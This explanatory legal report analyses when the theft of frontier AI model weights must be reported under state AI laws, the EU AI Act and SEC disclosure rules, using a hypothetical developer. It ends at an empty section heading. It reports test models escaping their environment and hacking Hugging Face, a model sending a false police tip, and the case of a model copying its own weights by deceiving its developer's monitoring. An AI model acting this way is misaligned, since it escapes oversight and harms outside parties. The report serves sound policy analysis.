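# When the Theft of AI Model Weights Must Also Be Reported Under General Cybersecurity, Securities and Data Protection Law

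## What a weight theft is, and how a reporting duty works

Model weights are the numerical parameters that an AI model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Weight theft, or exfiltration, is the unauthorized copying of weights out of the developer's control. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability, may have to report such a theft under AI-specific laws. It may also have to report it under broader laws on cybersecurity, securities and personal data, because the same event is a computer intrusion, a loss to shareholders and sometimes a leak of private information. These laws differ in which events must be reported, how soon and to whom.

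### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long chain of simple calculations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes weights as numbers that scale the signals passing between the network's neurons and so determine how an input turns into an output. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the outputs are good. The final weights are stored as a set of files. The research organization RAND (2024) put the size of frontier models' weights in the terabytes. For example, a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection running at full speed can transfer in under half an hour.

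The size of the weights helps the defender a little, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than one of a few documents. But a thief avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the network fits together, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer that from the weights.

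A developer cannot cancel stolen weights the way a company can change a leaked password or a bank can cancel a stolen card number. The files work without any connection to the developer's servers, so the developer cannot switch the copy off or apply the account bans, usage monitoring and content filters that run on those servers. A model's training to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but a thief can undo much of it with further training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that nobody can recall weights that developers publish on purpose, and that users can get around the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the same concern about stolen weights and adds that a thief has none of the reputational, legal or commercial reasons for caution that a legitimate developer has.

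Reporting a theft will not bring the weights back, but it can let a government prepare for misuse, let other developers check for the same weakness, and let investors or customers reconsider their position. Most of this is more useful in the first days than after a month.

Weight theft differs from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Distillation extracts some of a model's abilities through its ordinary interface, without taking the weights. US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

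Few cases are known. RAND counted one instance, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and pointed to a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both seem to have leaked through people the developer had given access to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025. Thefts may still have gone undisclosed, because few laws would have forced a developer to make one public.

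### No general US law on disclosing AI incidents

No single federal law in the United States governs the disclosure of AI incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September 2026, that no federal statute is aimed at companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and that no broad rule requires AI developers to tell the public about dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Under more general laws, public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and all 50 states require notice to individuals when certain personal information leaks, though there is no comprehensive federal data breach law. Several states have also passed their own AI laws in what CSIS describes as the absence of a federal framework.

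Eleven AI bills in Congress cleared committee over the summer of 2026, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A week later, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) described a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

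The White House has moved faster than Congress, though without a statute. In October 2026 its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it assigned a Pentagon official to design a process for labs to flag breaches and hacks. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these steps and the guidance that three federal agencies published at about the same time. The guidance is voluntary and mainly concerns incidents caused by an AI system itself, when an agent oversteps the controls its operator has set. It treats attacks on a developer's computers and files, such as an outsider's theft of weights, as ordinary cybersecurity incidents.

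### The five parts of a reporting duty

There is no general law to consult, so a developer has to check each reporting duty separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, offers a starting definition. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority, within a defined window, that a qualifying event has happened. It distinguishes this from information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, and from incident response, which means containing the damage. The definition implies most of the parts of a reporting duty: who is covered, what triggers it, the deadline, who receives the report, and what the report must contain.

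*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a different breakdown, with seven dimensions that include whether reporting is voluntary and whether the reporter can stay anonymous. Those two matter when designing a reporting system but not when a named company is legally required to report. The paper also excludes security incidents from its scope.

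Which companies a reporting duty covers is usually the easiest part to settle. Coverage may depend on revenue, a stock exchange listing, the sector a company works in, or where its customers live. California, for example, requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess certain severe risks. Such thresholds spare small firms the paperwork but sometimes miss a small firm with a dangerous model.

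The trigger of a reporting duty is the set of facts that makes an incident reportable, and most of the difficulty with weight theft lies in the trigger. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that most policy definitions of an AI incident depend on harm that has already occurred, while some broader ones include events that could have caused harm. A theft of weights may do no visible damage for months. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that governments know far less about frontier AI than the companies do, and that reporting exists to narrow this gap. They argue that a trigger defeats this purpose if a company must know how dangerous an event was before it has to report. They would make model theft reportable even when it has caused no harm.

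The usual objection is that broad definitions of a reportable incident can produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost. The Frontier Model Forum gives this warning and would leave near misses and weak warning signs to voluntary channels. The concern is fair for failed break-ins, which large companies face all the time. It applies much less to a confirmed theft of a complete set of frontier weights, which is rare and fairly easy to define.

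A reporting deadline has a length and a starting event, and the starting event often matters more. Hoefer gives an example from another kind of AI incident, in which a model under test at Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, which was fairly soon after detection but more than two months after the tip. Some deadlines instead start from a decision by the company. US securities rules allow four business days to report an incident after the company decides that it is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would probably consider it.

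Short deadlines also make accurate reporting harder. The Forum complains of deadlines set as if a company had already finished its root-cause analysis. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident. A law may also allow companies to delay reporting. SecurityWeek's *DHS Publishes New Recommendations on Cyber Incident Reporting* covers recommendations in which the US Department of Homeland Security described cases where reporting might wait because it would endanger national security, public safety or a police investigation.

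Reports go to a wider range of recipients than the Forum's definition suggests, since it covers only public authorities. A report of a critical safety incident in California goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A securities disclosure is public, so the thief and the company's competitors can read it. A breach notice may go to the individual whose data leaked. Whether a report stays confidential affects what a company can prudently write in it, particularly while the intruder may still be inside the network.

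Arnold and Llerena say that the existing state AI laws require a report to contain little more than the date of the event and a brief summary. The securities rules go further, requiring the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company's finances. A more detailed report is more useful to the agency and, as Hoefer points out, to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew and when. Wei and Heim note that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment, because the prospect of a fine discourages candor.

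### What each law protects

The triggers differ mainly because the laws protect different people and things. HIPAA Journal lists national security, economic security, public safety, consumers, investors and privacy among the concerns behind US cyber incident rules. The laws relevant to weight theft divide roughly as follows.

- California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act protect the public from serious harm that AI might cause, so their triggers lean heavily on death, injury and other grave damage.
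- The rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, protect investors, so the test is whether the incident is material.
- CIRCIA, a US law of 2022, protects critical infrastructure such as power and hospitals, and looks to serious effects on the systems and operations of the organizations it covers.
- NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, protects the network services on which the economy relies, and gives weight to disruption and loss.
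- The EU's Cyber Resilience Act protects the users of software and connected devices, and is concerned with attacks on the security of those products.
- The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the US state breach laws protect individuals, so everything depends on whether personal data was involved.

Weights don't fit neatly into this list. They are a trade secret and potentially a public danger, but they are not a service that can go down, and nobody would ordinarily think of them as a customer's personal record. A theft therefore tends to become reportable because of one of its consequences, which vary from case to case.

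### The Company A case

A hypothetical theft allows the laws to be compared on the same facts. Company A is a frontier developer with shares listed in the United States and annual revenue above $500 million. Its EU subsidiary sells access to its models through a chat service and an API, which lets other companies' software use the models. The events take place over four days.

| Time | What happens |
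|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Monitoring flags a large outbound transfer. |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | Staff confirm that an outsider copied the full weights of an unreleased model. |
| Thursday, 17:00 | Management concludes that the loss is material. |

Nobody is injured, and no service stops. In variant 1, the intruder took only the weights. In variant 2, the same server also held the chat logs of 40,000 people, some of them in the EU, and the intruder had access to those too.

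A listed frontier developer is a realistic assumption. Hoefer's article notes that Anthropic filed a Form S-1 with the SEC in late October 2026 for a planned initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. The revenue figure and the EU subsidiary are chosen to bring the company within the scope of as many laws as possible, so that when a duty doesn't apply, the reason will usually be its trigger, not the company's size or location.

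The timetable separates three moments that might be hard to tell apart in a real investigation. Monday's alert raises only a suspicion, since large transfers can also be innocent, such as backups. The company learns of the theft 48 hours later, and judges how much it matters to investors 32 hours after that. A law whose deadline runs from awareness has to specify whether the alert counts as awareness.

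The scenario also deliberately involves no injury or disruption. An intruder who wants to use a model quietly has good reason to leave the developer's services running, and copying a file does not remove the original. Because the model is unreleased, no customer would notice a problem with it. The chat logs in variant 2 do not change the danger from the stolen model, but they bring in a separate group of laws because an outsider could have read 40,000 people's information.

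## What the AI-specific laws require after a weight theft

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents to the state, and the EU's AI Act contains a similar duty. All three state laws explicitly mention the theft of weights. But none of them would require Company A to report the theft of its unreleased model, because a theft must be reported only once it has hurt someone. The AI Act might require a report, depending partly on whether Company A has signed a voluntary code.

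### California's injury condition

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and the other two states copied much of it. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the developer has released them. Company A's model, as a frontier model, would exceed that threshold. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

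- unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

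A developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Company A's weights were exfiltrated, but the category for weight theft does not cover the loss because nobody has been injured.

A single minor injury would meet the condition, but the injury must already have happened. Suppose that eight months after the theft, somebody uses the stolen model to help make a poison, and one person falls ill. The theft would then arguably have resulted in bodily injury, and the 15 days would start when Company A discovered that it had. But Company A cannot monitor a stolen copy, so it would have to rely on the police or the press to trace the poisoning to its model. The statute also does not specify how direct the link must be when the thief's own decisions come between the theft and the injury.

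If a developer finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, SB 53 requires it to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule shortens the reporting deadline without widening the definition of a critical safety incident, so a theft that creates a grave risk but has not yet injured anyone still falls outside the definition.

Of the other categories, catastrophic harm is the most likely to cover the theft. To count as catastrophic under the statute, the harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property losses above $1 billion, and intangible property counts. A developer might well value exclusive control of a leading model at more than $1 billion, although the training costs that RAND cites are far lower. A fall in Company A's share price would not count toward the $1 billion, because lost equity value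 is not property loss, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

The larger obstacle is that the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model itself gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. In the Company A case, a human outsider stole the weights and the model did nothing. "Evading" describes something the model does, although a lawyer could argue that a stolen model has evaded its developer's control.

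The result might change if an AI carried out the theft. An AI agent that broke in and copied the weights without human oversight would be committing a cyberattack, so the main obstacle to requiring a report would be the $1 billion threshold. A model that copied its own weights out of the company by deceiving its developer's monitoring could fall under the deception category, which requires neither an injury nor a minimum loss. California may therefore require a report when a model takes its own weights but not when a foreign intelligence service steals them, even though the intelligence service is probably better placed to misuse the copy.

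SB 53 does require large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. Company A must therefore publish its precautions for the kind of file that was stolen, but it need not report that they failed unless its framework promised to tell the state about any weight theft. The statute requires these developers to comply with their frameworks, so breaking that promise would break the law.

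Company A could also report voluntarily. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially. But SB 53's exemption from the state's public records law applies to reports of critical safety incidents, and a theft without injury is not one. Other exemptions may well protect such a report, but a cautious lawyer would check before Company A described its security failure to a state agency.

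### New York and Illinois

New York first took a different approach, which did not require an injury. The version of its RAISE Act passed in June 2025 and signed that December used the term "safety incident". The New York State Senate's 2025 text defined this to include theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release, unauthorized access or escape of a frontier model's weights, if the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Developers would have had 72 hours to report to the state's homeland security and emergency services division, according to the National Law Review's description after the signing.

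Company A would probably have had to report under that version. An outsider holds the complete weights of a frontier model and can strip out its safety training, which is fairly good evidence of increased risk. Staff confirmed the theft on Wednesday at 09:00, so the report would have been due by Saturday at 09:00. Company A could still have disputed that the theft increased risk, for instance by arguing that the model was no more dangerous than others already available. Arnold and Llerena see this weakness in triggers that require a company to judge how dangerous an event was before reporting it.

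The governor negotiated changes to the 2025 wording with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives March 27, 2026, as the date the governor signed them. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the earlier text and adopts California's four categories almost word for word, including the injury condition. It keeps New York's 72-hour deadline but drops the trigger that would have made the deadline useful for weight theft.

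Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which contains the same four categories and the same condition. The three laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines and in who receives the reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
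| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts with | Discovery of the incident | A determination that it occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Theft of weights without injury | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

The New York text joins its two starting events with "or" and does not specify which one governs. A company that had strong evidence on Monday but reached a formal conclusion on Friday might try to count from Friday. The Illinois law does not allow this. *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that many of the Illinois duties begin only in 2028. The section on incident reports has no later start date of its own, however, so developers should expect it to apply from January 2027.

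The alternative routes fail in these two states for the same reasons as in California. Both statutes exclude lost equity value from property loss, and both require the model itself to do something before a catastrophic risk can materialize. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. However, Company A would owe no penalty for failing to report a theft that has injured nobody.

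New York could still close the gap without new legislation. The amended act allows the new office to consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, such as information about what happens after a critical safety incident and plans for sharing information. A rule that made every confirmed weight theft reportable would go well beyond those examples, and a developer could object that the office was rewriting a definition that lawmakers had deliberately narrowed. The office could more easily defend a more modest rule, such as one requiring a periodic summary of security failures involving weights.

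In Illinois, the theft might become public through an audit. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they complied with the law's framework requirements, which include following their own published practices for securing weights. The auditor must describe any material deviation, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If the thief got in because Company A had ignored its own security rules, the public might learn something about the lapse, perhaps a year late, but the audit might have nothing to record if the company had followed them.

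### The Hugging Face hack and calls for wider triggers

An incident in July 2026 showed the limits of these definitions. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules. The state considered the hack to be below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

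The same high reporting threshold that excludes a quiet weight theft also excluded this incident, an actual intrusion into another company's systems in which OpenAI's weights were not stolen. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies now decide for themselves what to report after such escapes, and when and how to report it.

Several proposals would lower the threshold, but not all would cover weight theft. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as model conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face hack, but it would not cover Company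 A, where the confidential information belonged to the developer and the intruder was a person.

State officials have been less specific. In November 2026 the Governor of California published *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced recommendations that include expanding the reporting of safety incidents and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations have not changed the law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from the same month, also urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

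*The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the states' wording on access to, modification of and exfiltration of weights, but omits the phrase about death or bodily injury. Under that definition, unlike the states', Company A's theft would be a critical safety incident as soon as it happened, without proof of harm or increased risk. The bill also drops the injury condition for loss of control. These omissions suggest that the injury condition was a choice by state lawmakers rather than a necessity.

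### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The reporting rule in the EU's AI Act, Article 55, does not mention weight theft. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. These providers must track and document relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report it to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The deadline, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, is "without undue delay".

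The meaning of "serious incident" comes from Article 3(49). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
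- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper notes that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all, and that industry has criticized the resulting confusion.

This definition is wider than the American ones in that it has no $1 billion minimum for property damage and accepts indirect causes. But it still requires harm that has already occurred, so a theft that might lead to harm later does not satisfy it.

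In variant 1, where the intruder took only the weights, Company A's best argument against reporting is that there was no incident "of an AI system". The intruder copied files from a server, and every system that Company A runs kept working. If the AI Office rejected that argument, the next question would be whether the theft caused serious harm to property. The weights are a valuable trade secret, and losing the secrecy could count as such harm. But Company A still has its files, and lawmakers probably had in mind harm to other people's property more than a developer's own loss. The text does not settle either question.

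Variant 2, in which the intruder also had access to 40,000 people's chat logs, offers another possible ground for reporting. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a failure to secure the logs might infringe an obligation that protects such rights. The break-in alone would not prove an infringement, since an intruder can sometimes defeat security that meets the legal standard. Even if the AI Office accepted the argument, the report would be due because of the logs, not the weights.

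### The Code of Practice's five-day deadline

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, addresses weight theft much more directly. Signing it is voluntary, and the AI Act allows providers to rely on it to show that they meet their obligations. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, counted from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A signatory has two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

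The five-day category expressly includes the exfiltration of model weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. An incident can fall into this category even if nobody is injured, and the deadline is half the ten days allowed for reporting a death. The signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

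If Company A has signed the Code, its first report is due by 09:00 on Monday, because it confirmed the theft at 09:00 on the previous Wednesday. The timetable does not depend on whether management considers the loss material or on what the thief does with the model. Under the Code, Company A should file the first report even if it does not yet understand how the intruder got in, and it can add the missing details in later reports.

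The Code therefore seems to reach further than the Act, which has no category for cybersecurity breaches. Commitment 9 is meant to help companies carry out the duty in Article 55, but a voluntary code cannot widen a definition in a statute. A signatory that missed the five-day deadline could argue that it had broken a commitment but not the law, because the theft was never a serious incident under Article 3(49). The AI Office could answer that the signatory had accepted the Code's interpretation of the duty by signing. A company that has not signed can more easily argue that the theft was not a serious incident, but it still has to show the AI Office another adequate way of complying with the Act.

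Most leading Western developers have signed the code of practice. The Commission's list from August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 9, and Meta refused to sign. The same theft could therefore put Google under a firm five-day deadline, while Meta could dispute whether the legal definitions cover it.

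### Was the Hugging Face hack reportable in the EU?

The Hugging Face hack was an early test of the EU reporting duty. OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office and the public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the hack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report even in this case. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes, so filing a report carried less legal risk than it might seem.

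The AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act applied to the incidents.

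Within a few months, OpenAI filed a report about one security incident but not about another, known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies. With a threshold this vague, one would expect a developer to report some incidents and not others.

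Article 55 may not cover unreleased models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Read literally, this means that the theft of a model its developer is still testing would not be reportable under Article 55, whatever damage it did. There is a reasonable argument that Article 55 does apply, because the Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen before training ends. It would be odd to require notice of a model's existence at that stage but not of its theft.

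Company A has a stronger argument for staying silent than OpenAI had. Both incidents involve models that were still inside the company, but OpenAI's models damaged the systems of an outside victim, Hugging Face, which could have reported the incident itself. So far, only Company A has lost anything from the theft. The AI Office can demand information about an incident it has heard of, as it did in October 2026, but only Company A and the thief know about this one.

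## Disclosure to investors under SEC rules

Company A must disclose the theft to its investors even though nobody has been hurt, because its management decided on Thursday that the loss was material. A larger company could lose equally good weights and reasonably decide that the loss was not material and did not have to be disclosed.

### Item 1.05, step by step

US-listed companies file Form 8-K to report important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form covers cybersecurity incidents. The SEC (2023) explained how the item works in the release that adopted it.

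A company first has to establish that a cybersecurity incident has occurred. Item 106 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's rules on what company filings must contain, defines the term. JD Supra summarizes the definition as an unauthorized occurrence on or through information systems that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the systems or the information on them. Stealing a copy of the weights meets this definition because it ends their confidentiality, even though the originals remain intact and available. The definition also covers a series of related occurrences, so copying the files in small pieces over a month counts as one incident rather than hundreds of trivial ones. It would also cover an employee's unauthorized copying, just as it covers the outsider's theft from Company A.

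The company must then decide "without unreasonable delay" whether the incident is material. The SEC had proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but softened the wording after companies objected that it would push them into premature conclusions. A company would still be delaying unreasonably if it put off a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, or revised its incident response plan to gain time. The company also doesn't need to know the full extent of an incident before judging whether it is material. For example, the SEC says that if an intrusion reaches what the company considers its "crown jewels", the company may know enough to decide while the investigation continues.

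The complete weights of an unreleased frontier model are a very clear case of crown jewels. Company A took 32 hours from confirming the theft to deciding that it was material. That looks prompt, since the SEC expects that most companies will be unable to decide on the day they discover an incident. Waiting several months to see whether the thief launched a rival product would be much harder to defend. The company can warn other developers and the government before it decides, because the SEC does not treat a warning as a decision that the incident is material.

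The decision that a theft is material starts a clock of four business days, which for Company A ends on the following Wednesday. Companies had asked the SEC for 15 business days, 30 days, or a clock that started only once they had contained the intrusion. The SEC refused, reasoning that a company that has just assessed an incident's effect already has most of the information the form requires. The clock does not start if a company decides that the theft is immaterial.

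The filing must describe only the material aspects of the incident and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company. The SEC dropped proposed requirements to state whether the incident was ongoing, whether the company had fixed the problem and whether data had been compromised. It also declined to require a separate statement of intellectual property losses, which some commenters had wanted. The company can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response.

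The company would still have to disclose that someone took the weights, because the theft is what makes the incident material. Describing them only as "certain proprietary files" would be risky. In October 2024 the email security company Mimecast paid $990,000 to settle SEC charges that it had played down a breach, partly by not describing what kind of source code the hackers took. Two of the five commissioners dissented because they considered the missing details immaterial, so a future commission might be more lenient.

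If the company lacks some of the required information, it must say so in the form and amend it within four business days of determining the missing information. Company A could therefore file on time without an estimate of lost sales and add one later. The company is legally responsible for the filing's accuracy, but the SEC softened the penalties for lateness. A company that files late does not lose its right to use Form S-3, a short form for selling new shares.

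Item 106 also requires companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks, how the board oversees them, and whether such risks have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to. Company A would have to discuss the theft again in its next annual report and describe the security processes that failed to prevent it.

### When stolen weights are material

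The SEC uses the same materiality test for a cyberattack as for any other event. Under Supreme Court decisions that the SEC cites, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important or if it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. When the consequences lie in the future, the Court's 1988 decision in *Basic v. Levinson* calls for balancing their probability against their size. Companies should resolve doubts in favor of investors.

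The result of this test depends heavily on the company's size. Suppose a theft has a one-in-five chance of costing a developer $10 billion in annual sales. The expected loss is $2 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. The expected loss would be about 3% of that, and the full loss about 15%. For Alphabet, Google's parent, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, the same losses would be 0.5% and 2.5%. Most investors would want to know about a one-in-five chance of losing 15% of sales, but it is more debatable whether they would want to know about the same chance of losing 2.5%.

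Most of a young developer's value depends on its models. A funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026), and Mowshowitz puts its money on hand at $131 billion. Much of the difference reflects what investors expect the company to earn from its current and future models.

Anthropic has also told investors in its prospectus that model weights are high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, as *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports. The company warns that copying or extracting its models could erode what sets its products apart, help competitors launch cheaper products, and reproduce its models' abilities without their safety controls. After such a warning, Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that a theft of its best weights did not matter to shareholders.

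The warning isn't conclusive, because companies list nearly everything that might go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. But once a theft has happened, a company cannot safely keep describing it as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for not updating the risk warnings in its reports after it discovered a privacy flaw in its social network Google+.

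Stolen weights may also matter less than they seem to. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months. On that estimate, only a quarter to a half of the lead would remain after a year even without a theft. PitchBook argues that Anthropic's more durable advantage is its coding product, Claude Code, because customers have built it into their software and compliance processes and switching would be costly. Copying the weights would not give a thief those customers.

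This argument is strongest for an old model that free models have nearly matched. It is weaker for Company A, whose stolen model is unreleased. Company A has not yet earned anything from its lead, and a competitor could study the model before customers can build it into their work.

A large company with many businesses can more easily conclude that a theft is immaterial. If someone stole the weights of Gemini, Alphabet would still have its search, advertising and cloud income. However, the theft could still be material, because investors might value Alphabet partly on its position in AI, and cloud customers might worry that the thief could reach their data. Stinson's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* notes the SEC's view that one incident affecting several companies may be reportable for some and not for others. Likewise, if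 two developers suffered similar thefts, investors might hear only from the smaller one.

### Putting a number on the loss

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC when it adopted the rule, compared losing millions of files in a cyberattack to losing a factory in a fire, as Cooley PubCo (2023) reports. The comparison fits stolen weights imperfectly, because a fire destroys the factory, whereas Company A still has its model and has lost only exclusive control of it. Its sales continue as before. It may not even record a write-down, since US accounting rules generally treat research spending as an expense when it occurs, not as an asset.

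The company's loss depends mostly on what the thief does next, which the company can't observe. An intelligence service that uses the model quietly might take no customers. A rival laboratory could study the model or use its answers to train a cheaper product, and the company might struggle to prove it. If the thief published the files, anyone with enough computers could run the model and undercut the company's prices. A price war would hurt a company with large fixed costs most, and Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing.

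Liability is even harder to estimate. People harmed by a stolen model might sue the developer for failing to protect it, but they would have to trace the harm to that model and overcome the argument that the thief caused it. Claims could total anywhere from nothing to more than the company could pay. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus says that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

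A company cannot use these difficulties as a reason not to file. The SEC rejected proposals for a numerical trigger, such as a percentage of revenue, because some serious harms are hard to quantify. It lists possible material effects that include damage to reputation, competitiveness and customer relationships, and the possibility of lawsuits or investigations. Company A could cite several of these before it had lost any sales.

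A breach at F5, an American company that makes networking equipment, shows that investors can react strongly to a theft even when it does not disrupt operations. In October 2025 F5 disclosed under Item 1.05 that state-backed hackers had taken some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. The company reported no material impact on its operations, but its shares fell by about a tenth the next day. Later that month it forecast slower sales growth, partly because it expected customers to hesitate after the breach. The comparison with model weights is imperfect, because F5's customers feared that hackers would use the stolen information to attack the customers' networks, while an AI developer's customers would be in less direct danger from a stolen model.

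### Which developers the rule covers

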